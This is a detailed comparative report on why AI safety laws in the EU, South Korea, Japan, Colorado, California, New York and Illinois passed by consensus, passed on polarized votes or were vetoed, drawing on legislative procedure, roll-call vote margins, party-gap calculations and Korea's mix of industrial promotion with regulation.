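# Why some AI safety bills pass by consensus while others polarize or get vetoed

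## The laws compared and the steps each had to pass

AI safety bills are proposed laws that aim to prevent harm by putting duties on the people who build or use artificial intelligence. Between 2024 and 2026, legislatures in Europe, East Asia and the United States voted on several large ones. The bills addressed similar risks but had very different outcomes. The European Union, South Korea and Japan each enacted a law for their whole territory. Colorado enacted one in 2024 and replaced it before any company had to obey it. California's governor vetoed a bill on the most powerful AI models in September 2024, then signed another on the same subject by the same state senator exactly a year later. New York and Illinois then enacted laws very similar to the second California bill.

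State legislators in the US introduced well over 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, and over 100 became law, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a bulletin from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The eight measures in this report all won their final votes, so comparing them cannot explain why most AI bills never get a vote.

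### The eight measures

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of the eight. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit, and adds separate duties for companies that build general-purpose models. The Act's requirements take effect in stages. In May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay implementation, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

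South Korea's AI Basic Act passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. In South Korea and Japan, a basic act is a framework law that sets national policy, creates institutions and leaves most of the detail to later rules. This one combines safety rules with state support for the AI industry, such as research money, computing facilities or training. The safety rules cover high-risk AI and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in its database of national AI policies.

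Japan's AI Promotion Act followed on 28 May 2025. It creates an AI Strategic Headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a national AI plan. Companies must make reasonable efforts in line with the act's principles and comply with the policies that public bodies make under it, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so, as White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* explains. The law firm classes it as a "fundamental law", or basic act.

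Colorado's SB 24-205 (Senate Bill 205 of 2024) dealt with AI in decisions about people's jobs, homes, loans and similar matters. It required the builders and users of such systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from an automated system. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024, but in May 2026, before those duties began, he signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops many of the original procedural obligations, including impact assessments.

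California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, addressed catastrophic risks from AI. It would have required developers of very large models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to keep the ability to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also provided for annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

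Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model they had judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of changes that removed the prohibition and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

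Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the most recent of these laws, on 6 July 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). It follows the same template as the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its one substantial addition is that, from 2028, the largest developers must undergo a yearly third-party audit, in which an independent outside body checks their safety practices.

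### Two families of bill

The American bills target either frontier models or particular high-risk applications, such as automated decision-making. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) divided state proposals the same way.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators need a test that a company can apply before anyone knows what a model can do, so they use computation, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets it at 10^25. Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded the 10^26 threshold in mid-2026, though analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027.

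A frontier bill is one that imposes duties concerning catastrophic harm on developers of frontier models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would not meet this definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the definition nearly word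 for word. Both states reserve the heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The second family regulates AI systems according to what they do to people, regardless of the model's size. Its central term is "consequential decision", which means a decision about a person's job, home, loan, insurance, health care, schooling or public services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) also listed legal services, but the official summary of the replacement act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), omits them. Bills of this kind bind both developers, the firms that build AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them on customers, staff or citizens. A bank, a landlord or a hospital can be a deployer. So can a small employer that uses a program to rank job applicants,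 even if the program took almost no computing power to train.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom asked whether the threshold for regulation should be based on a model's cost and computation or on a system's actual risks, regardless of those factors.

Laws outside the US are harder to divide this way. The EU AI Act has rules of both kinds. South Korea's law regulates high-risk AI by use and generative AI by type of system. Japan's act gives companies too few specific duties to classify.

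### The route through a US state legislature

All four states have a two-chamber legislature and an elected governor, and a bill takes much the same path in each. A committee hears witnesses and amends the text, and then the full chamber votes. The second chamber repeats the process. If it changes the bill, the first chamber has to agree to the changes, a step called concurrence in California.

Colorado's replacement act is a convenient example because it took only 13 days from introduction to signature. According to the Colorado General Assembly's record, it was introduced in the Senate on 1 May 2026. Two Senate committees amended it, and the Senate passed it on 7 May. The House sent it through two committees, changed it and passed it on 9 May. The Senate accepted the House's changes and passed the bill again on 12 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

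An ordinary bill in California needs 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. These are majorities of all 40 and all 80 seats, however many members vote. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no, so a member who dislikes a bill can withhold support without openly opposing it.

After both chambers pass a bill, the executive alone can stop it with a veto, which is a refusal to sign it. Legislators can override a veto with a large enough majority, but the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* describes overrides in that state as "extremely rare". In October 2024, the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) listed SB 1047 with the override question and the 27 Senate votes an override required, but the veto stood.

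The size of that majority and the effect of a governor taking no action vary by state. The California State Capitol Museum explains both rules for California. The rules for the other states come mainly from their constitutions: the Colorado Constitution's *Article IV, Section 11* (2020), New York's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014, published by the New York State Senate), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Constitution of the State of Illinois*. The Colorado Senate Republicans' *How a Bill Becomes a Law* adds the rules for bills that reach Colorado's governor late.

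| State | Votes to override a veto | If the governor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| California | Two-thirds of each chamber | The bill becomes law, normally after 12 days |
| Colorado | Two-thirds of each chamber; no override of a veto issued after the session ends | The bill becomes law after 10 days, or 30 if it arrives after the session |
| New York | Two-thirds of each chamber | The bill becomes law after 10 days, Sundays excluded; after final adjournment it fails at 30 days |
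| Illinois | Three-fifths of each chamber | The bill becomes law after 60 days |

New York's governor has unusually strong power over bills. The governor's time to act starts only when the legislature delivers a bill, which can be months after the vote. The New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* explains that after the final adjournment, a bill the governor doesn't sign is vetoed, with no message needed. The governor can use the time before signing to negotiate a chapter amendment, a change that the sponsor and legislative leaders agree to and that the legislature enacts in a later bill. MultiState reports that lawmakers introduced the bill amending the RAISE Act in January 2026, some weeks after Hochul had signed the act. During those weeks, neither the governor nor the sponsor expected the signed version to last.

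Illinois has a more formal version of the same bargain. Its governor can return a bill with specific recommended changes, which each chamber can accept by a simple majority. In both states, a governor who dislikes part of a bill can push for changes without rejecting the whole bill.

Legislators and governors make these choices with elections ahead of them, and outside groups can spend money to influence those elections. Super PACs, for example, are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates.

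### Brussels, Seoul and Tokyo

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, where ministers represent the 27 national governments, each work out a position on the proposal. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation over the final text. Parliament and the Council must then approve the same wording. For a law such as the AI Act, the Council needs the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so it takes more than one government to block a text. The presidents of the two institutions sign the law, but neither can veto it.

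South Korea's legislature, the National Assembly, has a single chamber. A bill goes first to the committee for its subject, then to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews its legal form and wording, and finally to a vote of the full Assembly. According to the OECD, the AI Basic Act passed these stages on 26 November, 17 December and 26 December 2024, after legislators had merged 19 bills into one. The president may return a bill within 15 days, in which case the Assembly needs two-thirds of the members present to pass it again, but the AI Basic Act was not returned.

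In Japan, the cabinet drafts most of the bills that become law, including this one. In each house of the Diet, the Japanese parliament, a committee examines the bill and then the full house votes. If the upper house rejects the bill, the lower house can still enact it by a two-thirds vote of the members present. The Emperor promulgates the law and cannot refuse.

The European Commission and the Japanese cabinet influence bills mostly before the first vote, because bills they dislike are seldom introduced. An American governor may have little part in drafting a bill but can still sign or veto it after the legislature passes it.

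### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A bill passes by consensus when most members of every major party vote for it in the final vote. In a polarized vote, majorities of the main parties take opposite sides. The vote total alone doesn't distinguish the two, because a party with three-quarters of the seats can pass a bill by three to one without any votes from its opponents.

The party gap is a better guide. It is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of each party's voting members who vote yes. If 95% of one party and 60% of the other vote yes, the gap is large, at 35 points, but the bill still passes by consensus because most members of both parties supported it. If support in the second party falls to 20%, the gap grows to 75 points and the vote is polarized. The measure leaves out members who do not vote, which is a weakness in California, where a missing vote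 counts against the bill.

A veto comes after the legislature has voted, and it can follow either a consensus or a polarized vote. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after both chambers had passed it by wide margins.

Reversal after enactment is the repeal or replacement of a law after it has been passed and signed. Colorado's SB 24-205 is the one clear case among the eight. The EU's delay does not qualify, because it moved a deadline but left the duties in the statute. New York is harder to classify because, as in Colorado, a second bill rewrote a signed law. However, Governor Hochul and the sponsor had agreed on the rewrite before she signed, so it belongs with the bargaining that produced the law.

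A state or local law can also lose its force through preemption, in which a higher level of government's law overrides it. Congress can preempt state AI laws, and states can preempt local ones. California's SB 53 preempts local rules on frontier models, and Illinois's SB 315 preempts local regulation of AI.

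## How often bills pass by wide margins or are vetoed

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed by 260 votes to 1. In the California Assembly, SB 1047 passed by three to one and SB 53 by more than eight to one. Only the Korean margin is wide enough to establish consensus by itself. On each California bill, most of the Republicans who voted opposed it, and many members did not vote.

### The vote totals

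The Assembly figures below come from the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024 for SB 1047 and 2025 for SB 53). The Senate figures come from two bill-tracking services, FastDemocracy (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) and LegiScan (*CA SB53*, 2025). The Korean count comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*.

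| Bill | Vote | Yes | No | Not voting | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Senate, 21 May 2024 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 97.0% |
| SB 1047 | Assembly, 28 August 2024 | 48 | 16 | 15 | 75.0% |
| SB 1047 | Senate concurrence, 29 August 2024 | 30 | 9 | 1 | 76.9% |
| SB 53 | Senate, 28 May 2025 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| SB 53 | Assembly, 12 September 2025 | 59 | 7 | 14 | 89.4% |
| SB 53 | Senate concurrence, 13 September 2025 | 29 | 8 | 3 | 78.4% |
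| AI Basic Act | National Assembly, 26 December 2024 | 260 | 1 | 3 abstained | 98.5% |

The yes share is yes votes as a percentage of votes cast. For South Korea, votes cast include the three abstentions, because members there can formally abstain.

Some sources give different totals for the two Assembly votes. One likely reason is that California lets members change their votes after the roll call if nobody objects, so a reporter's count from the chamber can differ from the one in the Journal. On the day of the SB 1047 vote, for example, Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin switched from yes to no on an unrelated education bill.

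### Working out the party gap

The Journal lists members by name without their parties, so finding the party split requires matching each name to a party. On SB 1047, 46 of the 53 Democrats who voted (86.8%) were in favor, compared with 2 of the 11 Republicans (18.2%). The vote was polarized, with a party gap of 68.6 percentage points, even though the bill won three-quarters of the votes cast.

Earlier that afternoon, the Assembly had voted 73–0 to pass SB 942, a bill on identifying AI-generated content. The votes came from 58 Democrats and 15 Republicans, so the gap between the parties was zero and the vote was a consensus. Eight of the nine Republicans who opposed SB 1047 had voted for SB 942, so they did not object to all regulation of AI companies.

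The table below adds SB 53 and, for comparison, SB 63, a transport bill that split the Assembly entirely along party lines on the same night as SB 53.

| Bill | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no | Party gap | Gap if non-voters count as not supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024) | 58–0 | 15–0 | 0 points | 5.3 points |
| SB 1047 (2024) | 46–7 | 2–9 | 68.6 points | 62.4 points |
| SB 53 (2025) | 55–0 | 4–7 | 63.6 points | 71.7 points |
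| SB 63 (2025) | 46–0 | 0–20 | 100 points | 76.7 points |

The vote on SB 53 was also polarized, with seven of the eleven Republicans who voted opposing it. The gap between the parties was five points smaller than on SB 1047 when counting only members who voted, but nine points larger when counting all members. There is therefore no good reason to say the parties were closer on one bill than on the other.

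The clearer difference is among Democrats, the sponsor's own party. Seven of them voted against SB 1047 and nine more did not vote, while only five did not vote on SB 53 and none opposed it. The Assembly margin grew from 32 votes to 52 mainly because of this increase in Democratic support.

In California, not voting counts against a bill. Most of the members who did not vote on SB 1047 or SB 53 were present on the day of the vote. Of the 15 who did not vote on SB 1047, 13 voted on the next bill in the Journal. Of the 14 who did not vote on SB 53, 13 had voted on the bill just before it, including all nine Republicans in the group.

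The Asia Business Daily gives no party breakdown for the South Korean vote, but only four of the 264 members present did not vote yes. Even if all four came from one party, a majority of that party would still have voted yes as long as it had at least nine members present. If it had 100 members present, 96% would have voted yes, four points below a party whose members all voted yes.

### How the votes moved as the bills changed

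SB 1047 cleared three Senate committees by 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0, then passed the Senate floor 32–1. In the Assembly, votes against it rose at each step, from 8–0 in committee in June to 9–1 in early July, 11–3 in mid-August and 48–16 on the floor.

The early votes were unanimous partly because some members did not vote. When the Senate Appropriations Committee passed the bill 5–0 in May, neither of its two Republicans voted, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). Open States also recorded all three Republicans on the Assembly's privacy committee (Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover) as not voting in June, and all three voted no on the floor ten weeks later. The Senate's 32–1 vote may also understate opposition, since seven of the 40 senators did not vote, as LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows. But Irwin, a Democrat, voted for the bill in committee in June and against it in August.

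The bill lost votes even though its main late amendments made it less strict. Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that Wiener amended the bill substantially on 15 August in response to industry advice. The changes removed the penalty for perjury and a proposed new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Thirteen days later the Assembly cast more votes against the bill than at any earlier stage. Members may have learned more about it, heard from more of its opponents, or reached the point where they had to take a position, but a roll call can't distinguish these explanations.

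SB 53's margin in the Senate also fell, from 37–0 to 29–8 when the bill came back, but the two votes were on very different texts. The first vote was on 28 May 2025. In June, the expert group that Newsom had convened after the SB 1047 veto published its final report. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill was then used to advance the group's recommendations.

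Wiener narrowed the bill between the committee's first vote in July and its second in September, dropping the audit requirement and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, among other concessions. The committee had passed the bill 10–0 in July, with five members not voting. Even after these concessions, the September vote was 12–1. The official September tally, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025), shows that Dixon, the Republican vice-chair, voted yes, one Republican voted no and two others did not vote.

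Of the 16 Assembly members who voted against SB 1047, 12 were still in the Assembly for the vote on SB 53. Five of them voted yes: the Democrats Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia, and the Republicans Dixon and Kate Sanchez. Five did not vote. Only two, Hoover and Greg Wallis, voted no again. The other five votes against SB 53 all came from Republicans who had not been in the Assembly for SB 1047.

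That is decent evidence that the second bill was easier for its former opponents to accept. It does not show that the bill's text was the cause, because a year had passed and members knew that Newsom had vetoed the first bill and set up the process that shaped the second.

### Margins and vetoes

The final Senate votes on the two California bills were almost identical, at 30–9 for SB 1047 and 29–8 for SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, an outcome that the votes alone gave no basis for predicting.

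The votes on SB 1047 and SB 53 differed more in the Assembly than in the Senate, and the difference matters for a veto override. An override takes two-thirds of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 53 exceeded both thresholds, with 29 and 59. SB 1047 passed comfortably, with 30 votes in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly, but its Assembly total was six short of two-thirds. Its supporters would have needed to keep every yes vote and win over six Assembly members who had opposed it or not voted to override a veto.

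This arithmetic can't explain the veto, since a governor may sign a bill that passes by one vote or reject one that passes unanimously. Two bills are also too few to establish how often Newsom vetoes legislation with this much support. That would require his record on all the bills that reached him in those years, sorted by margin.

### What counts as a normal margin

SB 1047 was the last of 15 Senate bills that the Assembly passed in a row that afternoon, and by far the most contested, with 75% voting yes. Eleven of the 15 had no votes against them. The 14 bills other than SB 1047 averaged 98.4% yes, and the least popular of them, a recycling bill, got 84.7%.

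The sample is small and comes from a single day, and many of its bills dealt with fairly routine matters such as school attendance rules. The Assembly voted on SB 53, by contrast, late on the last scheduled night of the session, when more of the difficult bills were still pending. That night and early the next morning, the Assembly passed several bills by 79–0, two by 55–3, the transport bill by 46–20 and another by 41–29, which had the minimum number of yes votes needed to pass. SB 53's 59–7 vote falls in the middle of that group.

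South Korea's near-unanimous vote for the AI Basic Act looks much less remarkable when compared with earlier National Assembly votes. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (Lee, Kim and Jin, 2026) reports an average yes share of 96.1% across all bills that reached the floor of the 17th National Assembly (2004 to 2008). The AI Basic Act's share was 98.5%, only 2.4 points higher.

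The AI Basic Act may not have had more support than the typical bill. A few divisive votes pull the average down, so the median was probably higher than 96.1%. Lee and colleagues studied what divides legislators, so they followed a standard practice of discarding votes in which more than 97.5% of members agreed, because such votes reveal almost nothing about ideology. Their rule would have excluded the AI Basic Act. Removing these votes and the bills without usable roll calls left 494 of the 1,936 bills in their original records. In the final sample of 471, drawn from those more divisive votes, 88% of recorded votes were still yes.

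These figures are nearly two decades old, and the parties have changed since. If recent Assemblies have been more divided, a vote of 260 to 1 would be more unusual than this comparison suggests. Even so, the older record shows that a near-unanimous Korean vote doesn't necessarily reflect unusual enthusiasm for the bill.

### Bills that never reach a vote

According to Lee and colleagues, most of the bargaining over Korean bills takes place in committee, where legislators amend or withdraw contested provisions. This is largely why floor votes are so lopsided. Bills that haven't reached the floor by the end of the Assembly's term lapse automatically, so the 96.1% average covers only bills that reached a floor vote.

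Recorded votes are a biased sample of the disagreements among legislators. The Asia Business Daily noted that two finance bills did not come before the full Assembly on the day the AI Basic Act passed, so neither has a vote margin. By December 2024, legislators probably had a text of the AI Basic Act that hardly anyone wanted to oppose. The vote total doesn't show how far apart they had been when there were still 19 separate bills.

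Bills also fail in California, though a smaller share appear to fail in the first chamber. Senators introduced 891 bills in the first year of the 2023–24 session, and by late June 2024 the Senate had passed 659 of them, or 74%, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2024). Those bills then had to pass the Assembly.

The appropriations committee in each chamber also put both frontier bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, on its "suspense file", a list of bills with significant costs that the committee sets aside and later decides on as a batch. Many bills die there without a floor vote. Both bills came off the list in each chamber, with amendments each time. Even a bill that splits the floor vote has usually been through several rounds of screening and amendment first.

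Comparing vote margins across countries is risky because legislatures settle disputes at different stages. A legislature that settles them in committee will record near-unanimous floor votes even on bills that started out as controversial as SB 1047, so it will look less divided than one that settles them on the floor, even if its members disagree just as much.

### The Brookings study of state bills

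Explaining why some bills pass requires comparing them with bills that don't. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, attempted this with 386 AI bills from all 50 states. It recorded whether each had passed, failed or was still active on 20 October 2025.

Pass rates varied by subject. Of 114 bills on "responsible governance", which mostly set up institutions or rules for government itself, 44 (38.6%) passed. Of the bills on transparency and trust, 15.5% passed and 80% were still active. Bills to protect individuals, for instance from unfair automated decisions in health care, had the lowest pass rate. Most of the duties in the bills compared in this report resemble those in the transparency and individual-protection bills.

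The study then used qualitative comparative analysis to examine which kinds of state were associated with which outcomes. This method treats each case as a set of conditions and identifies combinations that tend to accompany a result. Unlike regression, it does not estimate each condition's average contribution. The six conditions were income per person, success in reducing poverty, human capital (education and technical skills), the business environment, the governor's party and the state's usual party leaning.

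Richer states and more highly educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates. States with stronger business environments had fewer failures, as did states that had done more to reduce poverty. A weak business environment was the condition most strongly linked to bills not passing. The combination of high income and a Democratic-leaning electorate was also linked to bills not passing.

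The finding on wealth and education is surprising because states with more money and expertise might be expected to be better at passing technical laws. Denford and colleagues suggest that wealthy states introduce so many bills that their legislatures become congested, and that educated states write more ambitious bills, which attract more scrutiny and divide the interested groups. They speculate that in rich Democratic states, powerful technology firms persuade legislators to stall. They did not test any of these explanations, and their analysis did not measure lobbying or how complex or ambitious a bill was.

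The results are also tentative because so few bills had passed or failed that the analysis mostly covered the absence of each outcome. The "not passed" category combines dead bills with bills still under consideration, and "not failed" combines enacted laws with the same pending bills. Low human capital appears in both categories, which makes sense only if it keeps bills pending. The pattern could change once more of those bills are settled.

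The study also uses state-level data, so it can't explain the outcome of a single bill. California is rich, highly educated and Democratic, so the study would lead one to expect bills to have trouble there, yet the state enacted SB 53 three weeks before the data cutoff. A year earlier, its governor had vetoed SB 1047. The state's income, education and party leaning hardly changed in between, so something else must explain the different outcomes.

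## Combining industrial promotion with safety rules: South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan each put their AI safety rules into a law that also supports the AI industry, and both laws passed with votes from government and opposition parties. One explanation, the bundling hypothesis, is that research money and data centres give legislators from every party and region a reason to vote yes, so the safety duties in the same bill pass too.

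It builds on the work of the political scientist Theodore Lowi, who sorted policies into types in a 1964 article and again in *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice* (1972). Distributive policy hands out benefits that a government can divide into small pieces, such as grants or local building projects. Each legislator can win something for their district, and taxpayers share the cost so widely that few notice it. Regulatory policy restricts what particular people or firms may do, so it creates losers with a reason to organise. Lowi argued that the type of policy shapes the politics around it. On that view, distributive bills should pass more quietly than regulatory ones.

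Lowi's policy types are hard to apply to real laws. *Comment on Theodore J. Lowi's 'The State in Politics'* describes how one scholar tried for a long time to separate them and failed, partly because government agencies often administered several types at once. South Korea's act is likewise both distributive and regulatory, and Lowi's scheme alone doesn't predict how legislators will treat such a mixture. The bundling hypothesis adds the claim that the benefits outweigh the restrictions.

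In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University, writes that South Korea's science ministry combined promotion and regulation in one bill to satisfy different interests, and suggests that this was a form of logrolling, or vote trading. Park advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU and later helped draft proposals to amend the resulting act, so the account draws on inside knowledge but is not neutral.

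### Four years of Korean bills

Legislators introduced the first Korean bill in July 2020, seven months after the government had called for a basic law on AI in a strategy document. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is also the telecommunications regulator, had one of its agencies prepare a draft. Members of the 21st National Assembly (2020–2024) proposed eleven bills. A subcommittee approved a combined version on 14 February 2023, but it did not advance further.

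According to Park, the main obstacle was a clause stating that the government should allow AI products first and regulate them later. Civic groups attacked the bill in March 2023, and in August the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the clause. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer whom Andrews interviewed for *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, also blamed concern about generative AI and deepfakes. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

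The 22nd Assembly started again with 19 bills. The liberal Democratic Party held a majority and could have passed a law alone, but President Yoon Suk Yeol, from the conservative People Power Party, could have vetoed it. On 13 November 2024 the two parties' policy chiefs agreed on an AI law, and a subcommittee approved a merged text eight days later, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*.

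Both sides gave something up. The subcommittee left out a list of prohibited AI uses, which civic groups had wanted, because companies feared excessive regulation. During its review, the 22nd Assembly dropped the allow-first clause, which the ministry had tried to keep. The committee also changed the term "high-risk AI" to "high-impact AI".

Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December, a week after the full committee had approved the bill, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The parties had agreed on the bill before the crisis, so the crisis can't have caused their agreement, though it could easily have ended it. The next committee meeting took place only three days after the impeachment.

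At that meeting, on 17 December, members of both parties objected. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, questioned the exemption for AI used in defence or national security. Kim said someone had tracked legislators' locations during the "recent insurrection" and asked whether the exemption might cover such uses. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to a late addition that let the ministry investigate suspected violations. A culture ministry official wanted companies to disclose lists of their training data.

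In response to the question about defence, the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, said later laws could deal with it. The committee's chair argued for passing the act first and amending it later to fix any gaps, and the committee approved the bill the same morning.

The full Assembly passed the act on 26 December by a margin typical of Korean bills, so the bargaining before the vote is better evidence of whether the industrial promotion provisions won anyone's support.

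### What the Korean act offers

Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists a dozen ways the act promotes AI. They include support for research, technical standards, training data, start-ups and skilled workers, and special help for small and medium-sized companies. The government can designate AI clusters, places where it concentrates support for companies, and must adopt policies to encourage data centres. The act also gives a legal basis to a national AI committee under the president and to an AI Safety Institute that studies risks.

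Gwangju, a city in the southwest, shows how a region could benefit. It had invested 426.9 billion won in an AI cluster since 2020 and planned to add a 900 billion won project by 2029. The act made the city's AI agency eligible for designation and support as a cluster agency. Two days after the vote, the mayor publicly thanked the Assembly members who had worked on the act, as the Asia Business Daily's *"AI Basic Act" Passed by National Assembly... Gwangju "AI Cluster" Gains Momentum* reports.

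The bundling hypothesis predicts this pattern, but Gwangju is one city, and the mayor's thanks don't show that the cluster provisions changed anyone's vote. Gwangju had also been building its cluster for years without the act. National support for AI predated the act too. *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee, 2025) describes a national AI strategy from 2019 and a 2022 plan to spend $786 million on AI chips over five years, so legislators who only wanted to fund AI did not need this act to do it.

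*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korean lawmakers have claimed 80–90% of the act is about promotion. Park's grouping of the act's 43 articles gives a lower figure. In it, 16 articles (37%) promote the industry, 10 deal mainly with institutions, 12 (28%) contain regulation and 5 are general. Even if the articles on institutions count as promotion, the total is only 60%. The count is crude because articles differ in length and importance, but regulation is clearly more than a small addition to the act.

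### What the Korean act requires

The regulatory part covers four groups of companies or systems.

| Who or what the act covers | Main duties |
|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
| Generative AI | Tell users in advance that a service uses AI, and label its output |
| Very large models | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry |
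| Large foreign providers without a Korean office | Appoint a representative in South Korea |

High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and that operate in a listed field. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten such fields, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree. Providers of high-impact AI must also tell users about it in advance and try to assess its effects on people's rights.

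The duty on very large models resembles a frontier bill, and Park writes that it drew partly on California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed three months before the Korean vote. It applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also use state-of-the-art technology and pose broad, significant risks. No Korean model had reached that threshold by early 2026, so the duty could affect only foreign developers. Legislators did not vote on the threshold, however, because the government set it after the act passed.

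The penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover under the EU AI Act. Choi identifies only three violations that can lead to a fine: failing to notify users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A company that neglects its risk management can therefore be fined only if it disobeys such an order.

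### Objections and the first year in force

Civic groups thought the act did too little. They had wanted it to ban some uses of AI, as the EU AI Act does. Many of its protections apply to "users" of AI, who are not always the people AI affects, such as a job applicant rejected by a program they may never have used.

Companies thought the act did too much, or at least was too vague. A December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance found that 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticised the act's broad definitions and even some of its promotion measures, describing the research mandates as rigid. Hwang Jeonga, a former scientist on the Assembly's science committee, proposed delaying enforcement for three years, but the committee did not support the proposal. The human rights commission urged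 caution about any delay.

The ministry instead made the act easier to comply with through decrees and guidelines. It said it would impose no fines for at least a year and investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. Park writes that the ministry also interpreted the act so that most deployers have no duties. A company that buys an AI system for its own business counts as a user whom the act protects, and the duties fall on the firms that develop or supply the system.

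The act took effect on 22 January 2026 on those terms. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (Cho, 2026) reports that by late September companies had sent 461 online enquiries to the ministry's help desk, including 212 about the transparency duties. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes, including lighter treatment of AI that a company uses only internally and a narrower definition of generative AI. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (Park Dong-hae, 2026), a report in the newspaper Busan Ilbo, adds that the ministry still hadn't finalised its detailed notices on high-impact AI and very large models, which it had published in draft in March and July.

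Legislators have kept trying to change the act, introducing nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (Ahn, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). The proposals don't follow strict party lines. A People Power Party member wanted the state to designate and manage high-risk models. One Democrat wanted new controls on AI agents, and another wanted to exempt simple image editing from the labelling rule. A member of the small left-wing Progressive Party wanted to classify AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact.

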